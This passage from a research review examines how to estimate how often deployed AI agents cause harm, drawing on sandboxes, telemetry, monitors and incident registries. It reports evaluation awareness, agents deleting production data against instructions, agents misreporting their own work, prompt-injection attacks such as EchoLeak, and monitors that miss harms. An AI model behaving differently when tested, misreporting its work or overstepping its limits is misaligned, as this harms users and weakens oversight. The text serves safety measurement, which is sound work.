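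Connecting the test to real accounts would fill some of these gaps, but the test could then cause the harm it is supposed to measure. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges this risk but argues that tests can become much more realistic without becoming much more dangerous, for example by giving agents goals that are unlikely to lead to serious harm. That now looks optimistic for the most capable agents, because OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that containment failed in several 2026 tests and the agents affected outside systems.

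### Hazards that designers plant

Designers plant hazards in sandboxed projects because projects without them would teach us little about risk. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes its scenarios as stress tests and says that violations are more frequent in them than in routine use. OSGuard also puts a hazard in every task, so its damage rates estimate the chance of harm when a hazard is present. Forecasting harm in ordinary work also requires knowing how often such hazards occur there, which the sandbox can't show.

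Designers also leave hazards out, which pushes the estimate down. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, surveyed 40 benchmarks that test how agents behave. None focuses mainly on robustness failures, in which an agent acts on invented information, makes small errors that grow over many steps, or behaves differently when the user rewords a request. They suspect that these failures are among the most common in real use. No benchmark in the survey tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when its software summarises a long conversation to save space. They also found that nobody had validated the benchmark results against incidents from deployed agents.

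Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 are sandboxed, four run real tools in containers, one uses live systems and one has a language model emulate the tools. "Sandboxed" is broader here than in the previous sections because it includes synthetic tools. Li and colleagues conclude that more realistic environments produce higher unsafe rates, and contrast 50–86% in OpenAgentSafety with 23.9% in ToolEmu. This comparison is weak evidence because the tasks differ and 23.9% is the rate for only the safest agent tested in ToolEmu, while the OpenAgentSafety figure is a range.

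Their consistency check is more informative. They ran twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both hide malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target that is easier to meet by breaking rules. These are the unsafe rates of five of the models:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
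|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Kendall's W measures how well the four rankings agree. It is 1 when all rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. For the eleven models with complete data, it was 0.10 (p = 0.94), which shows no sign of agreement. InjecAgent contributes almost nothing to this result because ten of the eleven models scored 0%.

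The AgentDojo column needs checking before anyone relies on that result. Three models followed every hidden instruction there and none in InjecAgent, and the model that looks worst on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench looks best on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues attribute this to highly capable agents following all instructions, including planted ones, but a reversed score would produce the same pattern. They calculate the attack rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" value, which would be a mistake if that value already counts successful attacks. This is only a suspicion, but reversing the column in the published figures raises W to about 0.5, so the headline finding depends on whether the column is correct.

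Even without that column, Gemini 3.1 Pro's unsafe rate is 0%, 6% or 45%, depending on which hazard the designers chose, so none of these figures can serve as the model's base rate of harm.

### Backups, permissions and users who interrupt

Many sandboxes have no safeguards to prevent or limit the damage an agent does. On a real project, the agent's database password may allow reading but not deleting, there may be a nightly backup, and the user may notice something odd and stop the run. Leaving these out makes the harm estimate too high. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which presents a test of phone-using agents, warns against treating the test's scores as evidence that an agent is ready for deployment, since safe use also depends on product safeguards and monitoring.

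How much a safeguard matters depends on the definition of harm. A backup doesn't lower the rate of harm if harm means that the command deletes at least one row of the production database, because the deletion counts even if somebody restores the row ten minutes later. The backup may prevent most of the harm if harm means permanent data loss. A read-only password lowers the rate under both definitions.

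The way people use an agent can also increase the risk of harm. Li and colleagues count 26 benchmarks that give the agent only a fixed set of tools, and an agent with few tools can't do much harm. A user who gives the agent an administrator's password removes that limit. Singh and colleagues point out that operators can also mask failures, introduce delays and create ways of recovering that the test didn't include. If a user quietly repairs the agent's mistakes, the low rate of harm reflects the work of both, and it may not last when the agent runs overnight without the user.

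### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppose a model does harm in 10% of runs when it takes the situation to be real and in 2% when it recognises a test. If it recognises the test in 60% of sandbox runs, the measured rate of harm is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%, about half the rate in real use.

The better experiments on this effect directly change whether the model believes it is being tested. It isn't enough to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, because a task that looks artificial may also be more obviously dangerous, and the model might have refused it anyway.

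Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, located a pattern in the internal activations of open-weight models that tracks test awareness, then strengthened or weakened it and observed how the models behaved. Safety behaviour changed significantly, and the change differed between models. They also note that test awareness can make a model *more* likely to comply with a harmful request, if it infers that nothing real is at stake. The rate of harmful compliance measured in a sandbox would then be higher than the rate in deployment.

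*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and reports mixed results from other teams. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about being in a test causes models to take fewer covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that such reasoning makes the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted this kind of reasoning into open-weight models and found that it had little effect on benchmark behaviour. Of the three studies, the one by Schoen's team comes closest to measuring harmful actions.

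Telling a model that it is being evaluated can greatly change the results. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, describes an experiment that added a sentence before each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. Models then mentioned testing more often, and the bias fell greatly in almost all of them. The experiment measured biased answers rather than damage by agents.

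Another approach is to make the test more realistic and let the model infer whether it is being tested. In *ANCHOR* (2026), an auditor model creates harmful scenarios for a command-line agent. When the auditor also had tools to add details of a real job, such as project conventions and mundane files, the harm score fell from 98.6 to 88.2, while the catastrophic-risk score rose from 65.7 to 83.7. *ANCHOR* attributes the rise to the agent producing more complete, usable material when it had a realistic context. This mechanism is different from awareness of being tested, and a test that varies only realism can't easily separate the two. Both scores also measure severity, so they don't show how often harm occurs.

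Detecting test awareness is also difficult. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a check in which researchers asked models whether they were in a test or in real use. GPT-5.2 said it was a test in seven of ten runs and was unsure in the other three. But some models treated the question as a sign of testing, so the answers don't show what they believed before they were asked. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognized one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work in which models trained on documents about how evaluations are designed scored as safer without mentioning a test.

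The remaining option is to remove the cues that reveal a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates cues in the task from cues in the environment, such as odd tool responses, and uses the institute's own Claude Code sessions as examples of real use. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) avoids fictional personas and lets the agent learn its situation from files and logs, because a model asked to imagine a scenario may misbehave just to play its part. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), from OpenAI, reports that test awareness in simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real traffic. Awareness probably makes most measured harm rates too low, but none of these experiments provides a correction factor that would work for another model or task.

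### The weakest necessary piece of evidence

With so many gaps, a reader needs some way of deciding what a sandbox result supports. Singh and colleagues propose a rule. They define fifteen dimensions of evidence, such as reproducibility, observability (whether the records capture what happened) and containment. For a claim $D$, the reviewer picks out the set $\text{Rel}(D)$ of dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument, and grades each as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. The support for the claim is at most the lowest of those grades:

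$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \min_{d \,\in\, \text{Rel}(D)} e(d)$$

Here $e(d)$ is the grade for dimension $d$. One of the paper's worked cases concerns agents tested in WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, and ToolSandbox, which provides simulated tools. Someone infers from a high success rate that the agent is safe to use with real accounts. Observability and reproducibility are Strong if the tests have fixed versions and complete records. The evidence on attacks and on real-world consequences is Weak if the tests omitted hidden malicious instructions and irreversible effects. Evidence that permission controls would limit what the agent can do with a real account is Absent, so the claim's overall grade is Absent. The result still supports the narrower claim that the agent completes these tasks with these sandboxed tools.

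Under this rule, running the same tests another 10,000 times doesn't strengthen the larger claim, because it doesn't provide the missing evidence about permissions. Changing the system can help more. If the coding agent gets a database password that doesn't allow deletions, the safety argument depends mainly on whether that restriction works, which is much easier to test than the agent's judgement. Singh and colleagues make the same point about safety interlocks on machines, and add that an interlock needs its own evidence.

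The rule is a way to reject a bad inference from a sandbox rate. It does not produce a harm probability, as the paper states explicitly. A claim graded Absent could concern an agent that does harm once in a million actions or once in ten. The grade also depends heavily on which dimensions the reviewer considers necessary, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree about that.

### Does a sandbox need to copy the world?

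In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) defend sandboxes against the complaint that they are unrealistic by comparing them to wind tunnels. Engineers comparing two wings need the same airflow and mountings for both, and the measurements are useful even though they don't guarantee how the wings will perform in untested conditions. Comparing two models likewise requires the same tools, tasks, scoring and budget. If a website changed between runs, nobody could tell whether the model or the website had caused a difference in results.

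Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test should forecast what the agent will do in real use, not just record whether a single run succeeded. Zhu and colleagues expect less of a test, but the disagreement is limited because they accept that live tests provide evidence that controlled tests can't, and they leave safety evaluations for further study.

Their defence holds for comparisons. If two models face the same 45 traps, the one that does less damage is safer under those conditions. It also holds for causal effects, measured by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. In the Caper experiment, for example, showing the approving model a command's observed effects cut harm on dangerous tasks by about ten percentage points, which is evidence that the traces help.

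A matched comparison doesn't show how many harms Caper would prevent at a company, because it doesn't measure how often commands there are dangerous. If the effect carries over unchanged, the traces would prevent about one harm per 10,000 commands where one command in a thousand is dangerous, and about a hundred where one in ten is. For the same reason, the comparison can't show whether an agent's risk estimate of 5% is calibrated for ordinary use.

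Even a ranking of models by sandbox harm rate can be wrong if some models detect the test more often than others. Suppose two models each cause harm in 10% of real runs and in 2% of runs they detect as tests. If one detects the test 60% of the time and the other 10%, their sandbox harm rates are 5.2% and 9.2%. The first looks much safer, although both would cause harm equally often in deployment.

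## What telemetry from deployed agents has shown

The hazards in telemetry arise naturally in real projects. If one project in two hundred has tests that point at the live database, about one in two hundred of the logged projects will too, provided the logs cover a fair sample. The agent is doing real work, with whatever permissions and backups are in place and users who may be impatient. But no program inspects the database when the session ends, so researchers have to infer from the log whether any harm occurred.

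### What a log holds

The log of a coding agent's session starts with the user's prompt. It then lists each tool call, such as a command to run the tests, and its result. It may also record whether the user approved or rejected the call, had set the software to approve everything, or interrupted the agent. A rejected call never runs, so it has no outcome to record.

*AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of sessions from coding agents that run in the cloud on GitHub, contains 28.5 million tool calls, an average of 45.6 per session. About 40% of the calls view, search or edit files, and 37% involve shell commands. A quarter of the sessions don't record which model ran, so they can't be used to check a particular model's estimates.

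User interruptions are a poor measure of harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by cause. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, partly because they are more likely to let the agent run without approving each step. Counting interruptions as harms would therefore make agents look nearly twice as dangerous when experienced users run them.

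Researchers therefore make their own labels. They draw a sample of sessions or tool calls and have a language model answer the same questions about each one. People label a small part of the sample by hand to check how often the model is right. The researchers then calculate a rate by dividing the number of cases with a given label by the exposure.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic applied this method to 998,481 tool calls made in late 2025 and early 2026 through its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. Claude classified each call based on its context, including the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. It classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% as having a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

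The 0.8% figure measures how often an agent took an action that could not be undone if it were a mistake, so it is closer to a measure of exposure than a count of harms. The study's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and most such emails are presumably what the business wanted. The figure could also miss the harm in the coding example, because a command that runs tests looks reversible unless the context shows that the settings point to the live database.

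Claude also scored each call's risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgement rather than fixed criteria for each level, and it treats the scores as comparisons, not precise measurements. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. The riskiest group it lists, planting hidden code to steal API keys, averaged 6.0. The scores rate severity, so they can't be converted into probabilities.

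There was a lot that Anthropic couldn't verify:

- It couldn't tell whether the actions were real. A financial trade may have been simulated, and the company believes that many of the apparent data thefts were safety tests. The riskiest part of this telemetry may therefore consist largely of other people's sandboxes.
- Its staff couldn't read the customers' records, for privacy reasons, and checked the labels against internal data where possible. Claude was nearly always right when it said that no human was involved, but it sometimes saw a human where there was none. That makes 73% probably too high, although a customer may also have people reviewing the agent's work in a place that the API traffic doesn't show.
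- It couldn't link separate API requests into sessions. If an agent changed a configuration file and did damage with it ten steps later, the analysis would treat the two steps as unrelated.

Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, and the resulting rate is a poor measure of the risk per session. Suppose 0.8% of calls are irreversible and sessions have 45.6 calls each, the average in *AgentLogs*. About 31% of sessions contain at least one irreversible call if those calls are scattered at random, but fewer than 4% do if they come in groups of ten.

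### When the developer objects

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20,574 whole coding sessions from 1,639 repositories. (A different Tang team tested models' risk knowledge in ToolEmu.) The sessions came from developers who had published their chat logs alongside their code or had opted in to a public logging tool.

An episode of misalignment is labeled only when the agent departs from what the developer asked for or meant and the developer visibly objects or corrects it in the conversation. GPT-5.4 read the sessions and proposed 29,896 episodes. In a second pass, the same model checked whether the quoted evidence supported each claim and rejected nearly half, leaving 16,118. The most common reason, in 36% of rejections, was that the claim faulted an agent for not doing something it might have done outside the chat log. Two experts then checked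 200 of the remaining episodes and estimated that 93% were genuine.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Botched a command or tool call | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some episodes have several labels. In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort or lost trust. For example, an agent said all ten parts of a task were complete, but the developer then got an error because a database column was missing. Another 8.4% caused easily reversible damage, such as breaking the build.

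Eleven episodes (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse. In one, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent changed the cloud configuration, which replaced the store of user accounts. According to the developer, this destroyed existing user data, and the agent's next change would have deleted the store again. Another agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work. Five of the 11 episodes affected systems outside the project.

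When a developer reports lost data during a session, the log contains something close to an observed consequence. Damage that the developer doesn't notice in time, such as an error that surfaces only at the monthly billing run, leaves no complaint in the session and therefore no episode. Tang and colleagues also point out that developers fix some mistakes, especially small coding errors, without mentioning them.

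The severity labels are too weak to treat eleven cases in 20,574 sessions, about one in 1,900, as a usable base rate for lasting damage. GPT-5.4 matched the experts' severity label in only 64% of the 100 episodes they checked, and the two experts had agreed with each other in only 71%. At a frequency of 0.07%, a sample of 100 would usually contain no hard-to-reverse cases, so the check can't test how well the model recognises them. Tang and colleagues reran 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8 and reported that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes. They reasonably take this as agreement that such damage is rare, but 2% is almost thirty times 0.07%, a large difference when estimating a probability.

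The measured rate also depends on how the label is defined. Baumann and colleagues, who collected 5,785 of these sessions, found that users push back against the agent's output in 41% of turns. Tang and colleagues count only about 5 episodes per 100 user turns in command-line sessions, and most of those sessions come from the same collection. An episode can last several turns and must include a specific failure by the agent, so the two figures can both be right.

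The sessions are also not fully independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the session count. There are about 13 sessions per repository, and after a session with an episode, the next session in the same repository also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. Companies that log their own products can sample more widely. A later Anthropic report on how people use Claude Code, for example, covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people.

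### OpenAI's internal agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures on the coding agents its staff use. Over about five months, language models labelled tens of millions of trajectories, each the record of one agent run, by the severity of any misaligned behaviour. About 1,000 trajectories triggered a moderate-severity alert, and none triggered an alert at the highest level.

Many of the moderate alerts came from deliberate tests, so to get a rate for ordinary work, an analyst would have to remove the tests from both the alerts and the trajectories. Even with the tests left in, there was at most one moderate alert per 20,000 trajectories, assuming "tens of millions" means at least 20 million.

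OpenAI also reported that the labelling had flagged every case that employees reported on their own. This is a useful check for missed cases, but its strength depends on how many reports there were. If employees had reported 20 cases, the labeller could still be missing up to 14% of similar cases, by the same formula that bounds the harm rate after a series of clean runs. Employees also report only what they notice, so the check is better at covering conspicuous harms, such as a wiped folder, than a small wrong change to a settings file, which both employees and the model could miss.

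The severity levels describe behaviour, so a higher level doesn't necessarily mean more damage. An agent could trigger a moderate alert by trying something forbidden and failing, while an agent that ran the tests against the live database by mistake might trigger none.

### Real exposure, judged behaviour

Put side by side, the three studies have much better denominators than outcome labels:

| | Exposure | What the label describes | Evidence of consequences |
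|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 998,481 tool calls | Risk, safeguards, human involvement, reversibility | What Claude inferred from the context of a single call |
| Tang and colleagues | 20,574 sessions | A failure that the developer objected to | What the conversation revealed before it ended |
| OpenAI | Tens of millions of trajectories | Severity of misaligned behaviour | Not part of the published counts |

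The number of actions or runs examined is known for all three datasets, and most of the tasks were real. But none of the datasets can be used to directly score an agent's estimate that a command has a 5% chance of destroying data, because none records whether each command destroyed data.

The closest substitute is the developer's objection. Because an objection is an event, a monitor could estimate the probability that one will occur before the session ends, and Tang and colleagues' labels could show whether those estimates were calibrated. This would be useful, though it would mostly forecast wasted effort. A risk score of 3.6 can't be checked this way, since no later event would make it right or wrong.

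### How false alarms swamp rare harms

Suppose a company has logs of a million sessions, 100 of which ended in harm. Its labeller mistakenly flags only 0.1% of the harmless sessions, which would be excellent for a language model reading long transcripts, but that still produces about 1,000 false alarms. If the labeller also catches 90 of the 100 harmful sessions, only about 8% of the about 1,090 flagged sessions contain harm.

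Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work through the same problem for posts on Pinterest that break the site's rules. Let $\theta$ be the true share of harmful cases, $r$ the share of those that the labeller catches, and $f$ the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. The measured share is

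$$\theta_L = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

As harm becomes rarer, the first term shrinks towards zero while the second approaches $f$. With $r = 90\%$ and $f = 0.1\%$, a million sessions give these results:

| Real harms | Harms caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (5%) | 45,000 | 950 | 98% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 100 (0.01%) | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
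| 10 (0.001%) | 9 | 1,000 | 1% |

The same labeller works very well in the first row but is nearly useless in the last. In the third row, the measured rate is 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.01%. Retraining a well-calibrated agent to match these labels would make its estimates worse.

This problem could affect Anthropic's 0.8% figure. If Claude caught every irreversible action but wrongly marked 0.5% of reversible ones as irreversible, the true share would be about 0.3%, and most of the flagged actions would actually be reversible. A small error rate could therefore account for much of the 0.8%, though this doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

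### Correcting the rate

If $r$ and $f$ are known, the equation can be turned round:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_L - f}{r - f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to apply it to model judges, estimating both error rates from cases with known labels. In the example, it corrects the measured 0.109% to 0.01%.

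A small error in the estimate of $f$ can make the corrected figure badly wrong. If the company believes that $f$ is 0.09% when it is really 0.10%, the corrected figure is about 211 harms per million sessions instead of 100. If it believes $f$ is 0.11%, the corrected figure is negative. Estimating $f$ to within 10% of its true value takes about 400 observed false alarms, and people would have to label about 400,000 harmless sessions by hand to find that many.

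Reading the 1,090 flagged sessions is far less work and removes most of the false alarms, as far as a reader can recognise them from the log, but it doesn't find the ten harms that the labeller missed. Those are among almost 999,000 unflagged sessions, and a random sample of 10,000 unflagged sessions would have about a 10% chance of including any of them.

Dobi and colleagues partly address such rare cases by sampling risky-looking posts more heavily and giving each one less weight in the total, so the estimate still represents everything users saw. Suppose a rough risk score puts 10,000 of the million sessions in a suspicious group, which contains 80 of the 100 harms. Reviewers read 5,000 sessions from this group and 5,000 from the rest. They find about 40 harms in the suspicious group and double that to estimate 80, because they read half the group. A plain random sample of 10,000 sessions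 would contain about one harm.

The readers will probably find none of the remaining 20 harms in their 5,000 ordinary sessions, and finding none in a sample of that size is compatible with up to about 600 harms among the other 990,000. Weighted sampling works well for harms that look dangerous in advance, but much less well for harms from actions that look routine, such as running a test command.

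### When the labeller finds nothing

OpenAI's figures have the opposite weakness, since they leave more uncertainty about how many cases received no alert than about false alarms. With one moderate alert per 20,000 trajectories, the false-alarm rate at that level can hardly be above 0.005%, because false alarms can't outnumber alerts. All 1,000 alerts could still be mistaken, but a person can read that many records to check.

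Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) give an extreme example in *Catching One in Five*, a study of their own company's food and drink ordering agent that used generated conversations rather than real orders. The automatic quality gate flagged nothing in 100 conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. With $r = 0$ and $f = 0$, the measured rate is zero whatever the true rate is, so no correction can recover the true rate.

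The language model that scored the conversations had recorded many of the problems. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the contents of the cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed nearly all of the 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use those scores. Its verdicts depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and taken alone they showed a perfect record.

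OpenAI's zero at the highest level needs the same care, although there is no sign that its labelling is broken in this way. With at least 20 million trajectories and no top-level alerts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5 alerts per 10 million. To turn that into a limit on the events themselves, divide by the share of such events that the labeller would catch:

$$\theta \lesssim \frac{3}{rn}$$

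If the monitor detects half of the cases, the limit doubles to 3 per 10 million. If it detects one in a hundred, the limit is 150 per 10 million. Testers can estimate the detection rate by staging cases and counting those that raise no alert as well as those that do. They can't estimate it from trajectories without alerts, however many they collect.

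## Incident reports and the harms nobody reports

Some harms that telemetry misses become known because a person notices the damage and tells others. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a service that lets people build software by describing it to an AI, deleted a live production database. The user had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. He was Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had been posting about the project on X, and his account drew so much attention that Replit changed its agent. (Researchers have since rebuilt the event in a sandbox.)

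This real event closely resembles the hypothetical example of a test command that empties the live tables. But one well-known deletion isn't enough to estimate how often such deletions occur.

### How a harm drops out of the record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in a public incident database. Somebody must detect it, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it. The database must then pick up the disclosure, and the case must fall within its scope. The Replit deletion passed all six stages, helped by circumstances that many similar harms lack.

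Empty tables are easy to notice. If the agent had instead overwritten a few hundred phone numbers, Lemkin might have found out months later, or never. It was also easy to identify the agent as the cause, because it was working on his project and its commands were in the chat. In a company where engineers, scheduled scripts and several agents all write to the same database, someone might wrongly blame a script that ran the same night.

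Lemkin also had a record of the session, but such records don't always last. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Lemkin could also choose whether to disclose the incident. An employee bound by a confidentiality agreement couldn't have posted the same story, and the employer would have had little reason to.

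Press coverage largely determines whether a database picks up a disclosure. The AI Incident Database (AIID), one of the best known, relies on volunteers, and 123 named contributors sent in 84% of its submissions. Most of them forward articles they come across. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. It lists as a limitation that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

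An incident database's scope depends on how it defines an incident. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), the AIID accepts harms and near harms, while AIAAIC, a similar database, also accepts controversies. A database limited to permanent losses might exclude the Replit deletion, since Lemkin later posted that a rollback had restored his data.

Losses at the six stages compound. If four in five harms get through each stage, 26% reach the database, and if only half do, fewer than 2% reach it. The recorded harms are also unrepresentative, because sudden, dramatic harms to articulate English speakers are much more likely to be recorded than slow or diffuse ones.

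### The Agent Incident Registry

General incident databases cover everything from deepfakes to car crashes and often don't record what an agent was able to do. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving agents, disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and press reports, found 602 candidates, and merged 115 duplicates. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation.

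The registry separates realized harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability. The Replit deletion counts as realized harm. EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data, counts as demonstrated capability because researchers showed it worked but nobody documented harm to a customer.

In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved realized harm. It would be easy to misread that as the chance that an agent does harm. Sorting the 336 records by how each event became public shows what the figure measures:

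| How the event became public | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 56 | 44 (79%) |
| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 (89%) |
| Vulnerability disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 164 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 336 | 81 (24%) |

Nearly three-quarters of the records describe a weakness that somebody found and published, usually before it had hurt anyone. If there were twice as many of these records, with the same tiny share involving harm, the overall harm rate would drop from 24% to about 15% without any agent being safer. The denominator also excludes sessions in which agents worked without incident.

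The share also depends heavily on a few publishers. One security-research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. When Kumar and colleagues resampled whole sources instead of single records, the 95% interval widened from 20–29% to 15–38%. Even the wider interval applies only to the records in this collection.

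Comparisons within the registry can mislead in the same way. Realized harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems, but much of this gap seems to reflect how the incidents were disclosed, so it doesn't justify multiplying harm estimates for autonomous agents by seven. Attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker make up 33 of the 59 records on autonomous systems, compared with only 7 of the 83 on assistants. The rest are mostly researchers' findings that hurt nobody. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue so that every group had the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares with realized harm were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

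A single curator assigned or settled the labels. The only check was a review of all 487 records by a second person who could see those labels, so it doesn't measure how often two people labeling independently would agree. The team discloses that its employer sells security products for agents.

### Failures without an attacker

Across the whole registry, 92 records describe failures that no attacker triggered. Of these failures, 87 caused actual harm, accounting for nearly half of the registry's 184 realized harms. They include destructive shell commands and agents that published material without being told to.

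Kumar and colleagues compared these cases with InjecAgent, one of the four benchmarks on which Li's team ran its models. InjecAgent combines 17 user tools with 62 attacker cases to make 1,054 test cases, which correspond to three of the registry's twelve kinds of system. Every test case contains an attacker's instruction, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database during a code freeze when no attacker is involved.

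InjecAgent was never meant to cover accidents, and OSGuard and OS-BLIND already test agents on harmless requests. The audit therefore finds a gap in one benchmark, which other sandboxes partly fill. The 92 records also don't show what share of a new benchmark should be accidents, because accidents and attacks become public by different routes. The records are most useful as a source of starting states. Each one describes a failure that somebody reported from outside the laboratory, so a researcher who rebuilds it doesn't have to guess whether such a failure could happen.

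### What users post on X

Users' posts are a source that doesn't depend on journalists. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected 3.4 million posts from X, dated between October 2025 and March 2026. Each post mentioned AI and either a problem or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a chat. The study looked for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer doesn't share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. One language model narrowed the posts to 183,420 possible cases, and another found clear evidence in 895 of them. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

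In one incident, Claude Code ran a command that deleted a whole production system containing two and a half years of students' submissions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that such deletions may be blunders rather than scheming, but the motive doesn't affect whether a deletion should be labeled as harmful.

The AIID contained only a small fraction of the incidents, and the posts also miss many harms. Developers at companies often can't share transcripts, less technical users may not recognize that something odd has happened, and many people who do notice never post. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data, and that nobody can tell how much higher without the developers' internal records.

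Some of the 698 incidents may also be false. People can fake screenshots or misread an ordinary error, and 516 of the incidents only just qualified, with a score of 5 out of 9. The scoring model agreed well with human reviewers, but the test set had only 52 posts.

### From reports to a rate

If every report is genuine, the arithmetic for turning reports into a rate is simple:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reports}}{\text{reporting rate} \times \text{exposure}}$$

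Suppose a company receives 12 reports of deleted data from 10 million sessions (these numbers are invented). The true rate then depends on the share of such harms that people report:

| Reporting rate | Harms in 10 million sessions | Harms per million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 60 | 6 |
| 5% | 240 | 24 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 120 |

With only 12 reports, chance also affects the estimate. The standard 95% interval for a count of 12 is about 6 to 21, which at a 20% reporting rate means between 3 and 10.5 harms per million. That range is narrow compared with the twentyfold difference between the estimates at reporting rates of 20% and 1%. Collecting ten times as many sessions would narrow the interval but would not reduce the uncertainty about the reporting rate.

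False reports make the formula overstate the harm. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses separate reporting rates for people who were harmed and people who weren't. If one harmless session in a million leads to a false report, then about ten of the company's 12 reports are false. If users report 20% of real harms, the true rate is then 1 per million sessions instead of 6. The correction has the same form as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, with users in place of the language model that labels sessions.

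Comparing risks within one system is easier than measuring them, because the overall reporting rate cancels out. Suppose sessions in which the agent holds a production password make up 4% of all sessions but 40% of reports, ten times their share of sessions. Part of the excess may arise because users report harms more readily when production data is involved. But if these sessions generate at most five times as many reports per harm as the average session, their risk is still at least twice the average. This follows from a result that Dai and colleagues prove, and a monitor could use it to decide which features of a session warrant a higher risk estimate.

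The result requires reports about one specific system and a known population of users. Dai and colleagues explicitly exclude accident catalogues like the AIID, which have neither.

### Estimating the missing cases from overlaps

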